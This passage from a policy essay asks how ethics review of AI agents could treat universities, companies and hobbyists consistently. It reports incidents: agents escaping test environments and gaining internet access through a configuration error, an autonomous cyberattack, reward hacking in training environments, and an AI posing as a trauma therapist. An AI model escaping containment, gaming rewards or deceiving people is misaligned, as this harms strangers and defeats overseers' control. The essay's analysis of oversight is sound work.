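A committee with the power to refuse could have prevented much of this, so the case is a better argument for stronger review than for no review. But the committee would still have missed some problems. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, told Horizons that she would have required the moderators' permission and a full explanation to participants afterwards, but might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. Catching that would have required someone to read the comments while the study was running.

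Research can also set a bad example. The moderators wanted the university to stop publication because they thought publication would encourage other researchers to do the same. Reddit then banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands of the university and the researchers, which probably deterred imitators more than the warning did. Reddit can also ban a company's or a hobbyist's accounts, which a university committee can't do.

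### Have AI companies adopted something like ethics review?

By late 2026, the leading AI companies had internal reviews somewhat like a committee's. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes three stages for a model: research, use by employees, and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

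During the research stage, OpenAI trains its models without live internet access and has teams of them try to escape. Before employees can use a model with access to the internet and company systems, OpenAI tests how it behaves and whether monitors would notice unsafe actions. The company says it has held back models that weren't ready, including GPT-6.1 Astra.

Like an ethics committee's reviews, these happen beforehand and can stop the work. But the reviewers work for the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group gives advice, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. The framework also deals only with severe harm, so it doesn't cover whether a stranger like Rob Pike would mind getting an email.

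The companies mostly explain these measures by pointing to things that went wrong. In August, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the risks underlined by the attack on Hugging Face and by early evidence that the Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the whole field would need shared safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

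OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access.

Some of these practices predate the incidents, so incidents can't explain all of them. OpenAI wrote most of the first version of its framework in December 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that companies' policies share. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that by August OpenAI considered its original framework obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

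Anthropic also acted before it knew about its break-ins. In April 2026, it stopped changing its training environments for about a month because too many of them let a model earn rewards without doing the task. It flagged more than 10% of them and required each repaired environment to be certified again before use. Anthropic admits that its staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so company reviewers can fail, just as university reviewers can.

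None of this seems to come from research ethics. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* models OpenAI's goal on aviation and nuclear power, where a company has to present evidence that something is safe before going ahead. That tradition aims to prevent accidents, and a plan could satisfy it completely without anyone having asked the people affected.

The nearest thing to an outside committee is a pilot scheme that OpenAI announced in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will examine its work from inside: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The rules cover conflicts of interest and when the assessors may publish. Academics follow similar rules, but so do auditors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the scheme much more restrictive than the "employee level"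 access that Altman had promised.

In one case, a company is influencing how researchers behave. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow certain practices. Testers should normally run the model without internet access, state in the prompt what it may and may not do, check that the task can be solved, and monitor each run as it happens. Anthropic can insist on this because testers depend on it for access to the model. Customers who use models with the normal safeguards don't have to follow these practices, so Anthropic in effect distinguishes testing from ordinary use by whether the safeguards are reduced.

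Legislators are responding to incidents too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its obligations under Californian and EU law. Those obligations concern severe risks, not the treatment of research subjects. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses the Hugging Face attack to argue that governments should require developers, deployers and even users to secure the systems they control. EconoTimes reports that in November California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments, and asked a court to order safeguards.

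The timing of these reviews and the companies' own explanations both suggest that the reviews came from incidents and safety engineering more than from research ethics. Staff who trained at universities may still have brought research ethics into them in ways that a company's announcements wouldn't mention.

### Hobbyists and agents that don't say what they are

There is even less sign that research rules influence hobbyists. MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous, and so had no journal, funder or employer to satisfy. That operator and Sage both changed their agents' instructions because of complaints, not because of a standard learned from university research.

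Companies don't seem to be following researchers' example either. Most of the products in the AI Agent Index don't disclose by default that they are AI systems, although this is one of the easiest precautions to take. If companies were copying good practice from research, disclosure would be an obvious place to start.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers have no settled rule on disclosure for companies to copy. The Zurich team hid the fact that its accounts were run by AI, and review committees approve mystery shopper studies, which depend on concealment. Hardly any university yet reviews studies because of what an agent can do, so we can't tell whether such a rule would spread to companies and hobbyists.

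A defender of research-only review also has to show that the review itself, rather than good research, sets the example. The *ScrapeBench* team chose to wait two seconds between requests without a committee requiring it, and a company could copy that from the paper. If people imitate published methods, universities could have the same influence by describing their precautions clearly, without making anyone wait for approval.

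Hobbyists might follow a research norm without hearing of it if a scaffold's developers made it a default setting. For example, OpenClaw could ask for the user's permission before an agent writes to anyone new. Many people would leave that setting on, though the operator of MJ Rathbun would probably have turned it off.

### How to find out

The simplest test of whether research norms spread to companies is timing. If companies adopt a precaution after universities start to require it, and before any scandal gives them another reason to, that would support the idea. Adopting precautions only after incidents, as companies mostly did in 2026, would count against it.

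Comparing two groups of companies would be more convincing. Suppose a few universities begin to review studies according to their agents' access, and their committees require agents to identify themselves. Researchers could then follow companies that hire heavily from those universities and companies that don't. If 20% of the agents in each group identify themselves at the start, and two years later 50% do in the first group and 35% in the second, the best estimate is that the universities' rule added 15 percentage points and that the other 15 points of the first group's rise would have happened anyway. If disclosure rose equally in both groups, the rule probably had no effect on companies.

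The result could be misleading if the companies that hire from careful universities were already becoming more careful, so the researchers would need several years of figures from before the change. They would also need to look at companies' unpublished tests, since a company might follow a journal's rules only in its papers. Outside assessors with access to internal records could check this.

To test this for hobbyists, someone could regularly sample public agents on platforms such as Moltbook and count how many disclose that they are AI agents and name a person to complain to. If universities changed their rules, scaffold developers kept their defaults, and those numbers stayed the same, it would be hard to argue that research sets the norm for people running agents at home.

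## What rule would treat research and commercial agents consistently?

If companies and hobbyists don't adopt research norms on their own, treating them the same as researchers requires a rule that covers all three groups. Lawmakers could exempt research from review wherever products are exempt, or require committees to review companies' research too. They could instead require review of any activity that puts people at risk for somebody else's benefit, or require one review for each study and each version of a product. These rules differ a lot in how well they protect strangers, and some people could ignore them.

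### Exempting research

Under an equal exemption, a researcher would not need a committee's approval to do anything with an agent that a company may do without it. Sven Ove Hansson rejects weakening the current ethical demands on research, although his view that research has a stronger claim to leniency than other activities seems to support this rule. He proposes instead that research ethics inspire stricter principles in other sectors.

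The double standard that Smithells complained of in medicine may also discourage careful testing. *Research ethics committees*, an article that discusses the Finnish rules, warns that the extra requirements for research may tempt doctors to keep introducing new treatments unsystematically. A company would face a similar temptation if testing a new setting on half its agents required paperwork but switching it on for all of them didn't.

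Michelle Meyer's A/B illusion is a good argument for this exemption, but Meyer doesn't conclude that research should go without review. Meyer thinks the Facebook and Cornell researchers should have voluntarily asked a committee to review their experiment, and told users about it afterwards.

The main drawback is that strangers would lose protection and get nothing in return. Companies don't need a committee's approval for anything they do with agents, so the exemption would cover every study, even one that breaks an agent's tools to see how the agent then treats people. A narrower version would exempt a study only if it used a released agent with its usual safeguards, for a task that customers set, and about as often as a customer would. It would cover a study in which an agent asks a few shops the price of a kettle, but not one in which an agent poses as a rape survivor on Reddit.

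Even the broad version wouldn't make the rules fully consistent, because the Common Rule would still apply. A federally funded team that recorded how shop staff reacted to an AI caller might still need a committee's approval, while a company doing the same wouldn't. To close that gap, the government would have to amend the Common Rule for every study that a company could also run, and most of those studies don't involve agents.

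### Sending companies to committees

The opposite rule would require committee review of all research, whoever pays for it. Its best-known advocate is James Grimmelmann, whose *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015) discusses Facebook's emotion study and an experiment in which the dating site OkCupid tried to match some users with incompatible people. The companies had neither the participants' consent nor a board's approval, both of which academics would typically have needed for such experiments.

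According to AcaWiki's summary of the essay *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, the existing rules protect subjects' health, safety and dignity, and spread the burdens and benefits of research fairly. They also keep researchers' self-interest from compromising a study and their dishonesty from damaging public trust. These reasons for the rules don't depend on who pays for the research. If anything, the concern about self-interest is stronger for a company that expects to make money from the result.

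Grimmelmann therefore wants the Common Rule to cover companies' research on social media users. According to AcaWiki, a company's institutional review board (IRB) would also be an internal control, because the company would have to find out what research its staff were doing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, could make companies disclose their research to users. Grimmelmann calls the essay's ideas about scope and oversight tentative, and thinks it is more urgent to stop "IRB laundering", in which a university avoids review by leaving enough of the work to a company.

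Schroeder (2016) proposes a minimum standard for all research on people. Someone outside the organisation running the study should oversee it, the study should have a specific and legitimate purpose, and subjects should give as much informed consent as possible.

Maryland already has a law that effectively extends the Common Rule to research in the state that isn't federally funded. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* reports Grimmelmann's argument that the Facebook and OkCupid experiments broke this law. Techdirt thinks this reading stretches the law and could make very basic experiments illegal in all sorts of industries. If Grimmelmann is right, Maryland shows that such a law achieves little when nobody enforces it, since companies seem to have kept running A/B tests.

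Ryan Calo, another legal scholar, suggested a milder version before the Facebook controversy, in *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013). The government or industry would commission a set of principles like the Belmont Report, and each company that did a lot of consumer research would then set up a small committee of employees with different kinds of training, such as law and engineering. Calo argued that university-style review would be wrong for companies, because they have to work quickly and on a large scale, protect trade secrets and satisfy investors.

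Calo's boards would quickly approve projects clearly meant to help consumers and examine others more closely. Calo would flag, for example, a study of how long cinema audiences will sit through advertisements before demanding a refund. An equivalent study of a shopping agent might test how often it can ask for a discount before shop staff hang up. Companies would have some reason to take part, because a good board could help them avoid scandals and might even earn them a safe harbour from FTC action. Calo admits that companies would find many ways to game the system. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Beyond the Common Rule* describes later work by Jules Polonetsky, Omer Tene and Joseph Jerome that builds on the idea.

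Calo designed these boards to protect consumers, but the people who most need protection from agents often aren't the company's customers. A committee of employees would probably notice if a shopping agent overcharged its users. It would have less reason to think about the waiter who answers the phone. Meyer sees a significant advantage in university boards because they must include someone from outside the institution. Companies could also include outsiders and still protect their trade secrets.

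The main problem with reviewing all research is the number of applications. President Bill Clinton and the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments were among those who wanted to extend the Common Rule to all research on people. According to *The Facebook study and the Common Rule*, the prevailing view has been that this would be cumbersome and impractical to enforce, particularly as most of the extra studies would be low-risk. Similarly, Britain's National Health Service doesn't send audits to ethics committees because the committees might be overwhelmed. The Times Higher Education opinion piece calls this administrative convenience and argues for extending review anyway, but concedes that nobody has worked out how.

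A rule that applies only to research is also easy to avoid by calling the work something else. *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study and Fail to Study Their Customers* uses the term "learning activities" because companies often study customers to check or improve their own products, and such studies may not count as research under American law. A company could describe almost any A/B test as a way to check or improve a product.

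Committees would also need to ask different questions about companies' tests. Mollen (2025) argues in *Prototype Ethics* that tests of technology in real settings need guidelines and independent oversight, but that these can't rely entirely on existing norms. Researchers often can't get everyone's consent or let people withdraw without severely altering the test. A committee that insisted on consent from every waiter would in effect ban the test of a booking agent. The committee could more usefully ask how many restaurants the agent will call, what it does when someone says no, and who can stop it.

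### Changing what triggers review

Carl Coleman proposed in 2019 that a committee should have to approve an activity beforehand if it exposes people to more than minimal risk for the potential benefit of others, whether or not anyone hopes to learn something from it. This fits the best argument for review, that somebody independent should consider the people who bear the risk. Under this rule, the operator of MJ Rathbun couldn't have avoided review by calling the agent a coding assistant instead of a social experiment.

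However, Coleman limits the proposal to activities that the federal government conducts or supports. It could cover a federal agency's agent that writes to the public and a university study with a federal grant, but not a privately funded test at OpenAI, a commercial shopping agent or a hobbyist. Research and other activities would face the same test if they were federally conducted or supported, but the rule would still treat federal and private activities differently.

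Lawmakers could apply the same trigger to everyone, although that goes beyond Coleman's proposal. The trigger could then also cover ordinary businesses that put outsiders at risk. A builder who swings a crane over a busy street may expose passers-by to more than minimal risk for a client's benefit, but hardly anyone would want an ethics committee to approve each crane. The rule would need an exception for risks that other laws already control in advance. Building sites would probably qualify, but most agents that write to strangers wouldn't.

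The main drawback is that someone, usually the operator, has to judge the risk before anything has gone wrong. If MJ Rathbun's operator is telling the truth, they didn't expect the agent to attack anyone and would probably have called the risk minimal. A list of warning signs would leave less to the operator's judgement. It could include an unreleased model, disabled safeguards, and permission to publish text about people without a human reading it first. The rule could also be stricter about access whose effects are harder to reverse, so an agent that sends emails would face more requirements than one that fills a shopping basket.

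### Reviewing each study and each version

Whatever triggers review, no committee could examine agents' actions one at a time. If a million agents each made 20 outside contacts a day, they would make 20 million in total. A reviewer who spent one minute on each could check 480 in eight hours, so checking them all would take nearly 42,000 reviewers working every day. Customers would also have to wait for approval before their agents could book a restaurant table.

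A committee could review a company's agents once per version, because the company's choice of model, scaffold and permissions largely determines how they treat strangers. Suppose the company releases a new version every two weeks and each review costs £165,000, 100 times the British estimate for an ordinary application. At 20 million contacts a day, the agents would make 280 million contacts per version, so the review would cost about 0.06 pence per contact. An ordinary review of the study that rings 200 shops would cost £8.25 per call.

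A product repeats much the same set-up millions of times, while a study may use an unusual one only once. This difference in scale is a good reason to review each study but not each use of a product.

Meyer comes closest to advocating this rule. Meyer thinks the law doesn't require proof of safety in advance for most innovations, and couldn't feasibly do so. But some products outside medicine, Meyer argues, are likely enough to cause serious harm that they should be tested on small groups before general release, as new drugs are. Testing every change would bring everything to a halt, but digital products are unusually quick and cheap to test, so their makers have less excuse for not testing them.

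The rule should also require monitoring after release, because small tests miss rare problems. Suppose an agent sends a defamatory message once in every 100,000 contacts. A trial of 10,000 contacts would have only about a 10% chance of producing one. After release, a million agents making 20 contacts a day would send about 200 such messages daily. The company would have to check samples of its agents' messages, give strangers a way to complain, and withdraw any version that caused too much harm.

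The hardest part is deciding what counts as a new version. Companies change their agents constantly, and reviewing every new instruction or bug fix would be slow and mostly pointless. But if companies could decide for themselves, they might call every change minor. A reasonable compromise would require a new review when a company replaces the model, gives the agent a new way to reach outsiders, or stops asking the user before a particular kind of action.

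University committees also have to deal with agents that change. Kerasidou and colleagues point out that the best AI technique for a project may change between its approval and its start. Their workshop recommended that Oxford try a "rolling review" of projects likely to change a lot. It also recommended training for committee members, a panel of specialists to advise them, and a register of studies that develop or use AI. The university has begun setting up the panel and the register, and is monitoring applications to see whether rolling review would help.

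These changes would make review of each study faster and better informed, though they apply only to university research. They could also work alongside product reviews. If a committee had already approved a version of a shopping agent, a university using that version with its normal settings would only need to explain what its study added. That might take a few minutes for a study that added only a record of what happened.

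### Five cases

The table shows when each rule would require someone to review an agent before it acts. It assumes that lawmakers extend Coleman's trigger to private activity, and that the university's agent writes emails without a person approving them. "Unenforceable" means the authorities would usually have no practical way to make the operator comply.

| Case | Equal exemption | Review of all research | Coleman's trigger, extended | Review by study and version |
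|---|---|---|---|---|
| University study that emails strangers | No | Yes | Yes, if the risk is more than minimal | Yes |
| Company's test of an unreleased model | No | Yes, with inspections | Yes, if it could affect outsiders seriously | Yes, as a study |
| A/B test of a shopping agent | No | Yes, but unenforceable if the company can call it quality improvement | Usually no | Only if it goes beyond the approved version |
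| Customer's restaurant booking | No | No | No | No, but the product's review covers it |
| Hobbyist's open-ended agent | No | If it is research, but unenforceable | If the risk is more than minimal, but unenforceable | For the software, but unenforceable for the hobbyist's changes |

The agents that broke into real systems in 2026 did so during tests, so a product review just before release would have come too late. The rule should therefore require companies to treat these tests as studies and get approval before starting them. It should be possible to enforce, because few companies develop the most powerful models and a regulator could inspect their records. OpenAI's internal reviews wouldn't be enough, because they aren't independent.

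None of the rules would require a customer to ask a committee before booking a table. Only version review would protect the waiter much, because a committee could limit how many restaurants an agent may call for one booking, or require the agent to say that it is an AI system. Reviewing all research wouldn't affect the booking, even if the agent called 200 restaurants.

Any rule would be hard to enforce against hobbyists, because the authorities may not find out who is running OpenClaw at home until after someone has complained, if they ever do. A version review could still lead the software's developers to choose careful default settings, but operators can change those. Against determined hobbyists, a law that lets victims identify and sue them would probably achieve more than prior review.

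### Starting with universities

A defender of research-only review could accept that a consistent rule would be better and still want to start with universities. Universities already have review committees, and their studies usually have written plans. Reviewing a few hundred agent studies would teach committees what to ask before lawmakers applied the system to products with millions of users. An unequal rule can also be better than no review at all, because it protects some people.

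A second step has some precedent, since Cambridge applied the recombinant DNA guidelines to companies within a year. But people were asking the government to extend the Common Rule to private research in the 1990s, and it still generally covers such research only if it has federal support. Companies are unlikely to take the second step voluntarily if it puts them at a disadvantage. The Times Higher Education piece describes this problem among think tanks, where shared research standards could help less reputable rivals that ignored them.

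So the defence that the rule is a first step is convincing only if the rule has a deadline. Lawmakers could, for example, make it expire after three years unless they had extended it to companies by then. Without such a deadline, researchers would have good reason to think the unequal treatment was permanent.

In the meantime, the rule would also have to pass the break-even test, probably by exempting polite, low-risk studies or deciding on them within days.

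Committees should also use the trial period to find out what works. Meyer suggests comparing several kinds of company review board, and several sets of rules for them, with each other and with having no board, but doubts that anyone will do it. Universities could run this comparison first. If three years of records showed that committees rarely changed a study in a way that protected strangers, lawmakers would have a reason to drop the rule instead of extending it.

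The weakest part of the defence is the choice of universities. They are the easiest place to start because they are used to having their research reviewed, but the most serious known incidents happened in tests at companies and a government institute. Lawmakers could instead start with tests that combine an unreleased model, disabled safeguards and any possible route to the internet, whoever runs them. This rule would still be unequal, since it would leave out shopping agents and hobbyists. But the tests it would cover have written plans and are run by only a few organisations, and delaying them by a few weeks would do little harm compared with another break-in.
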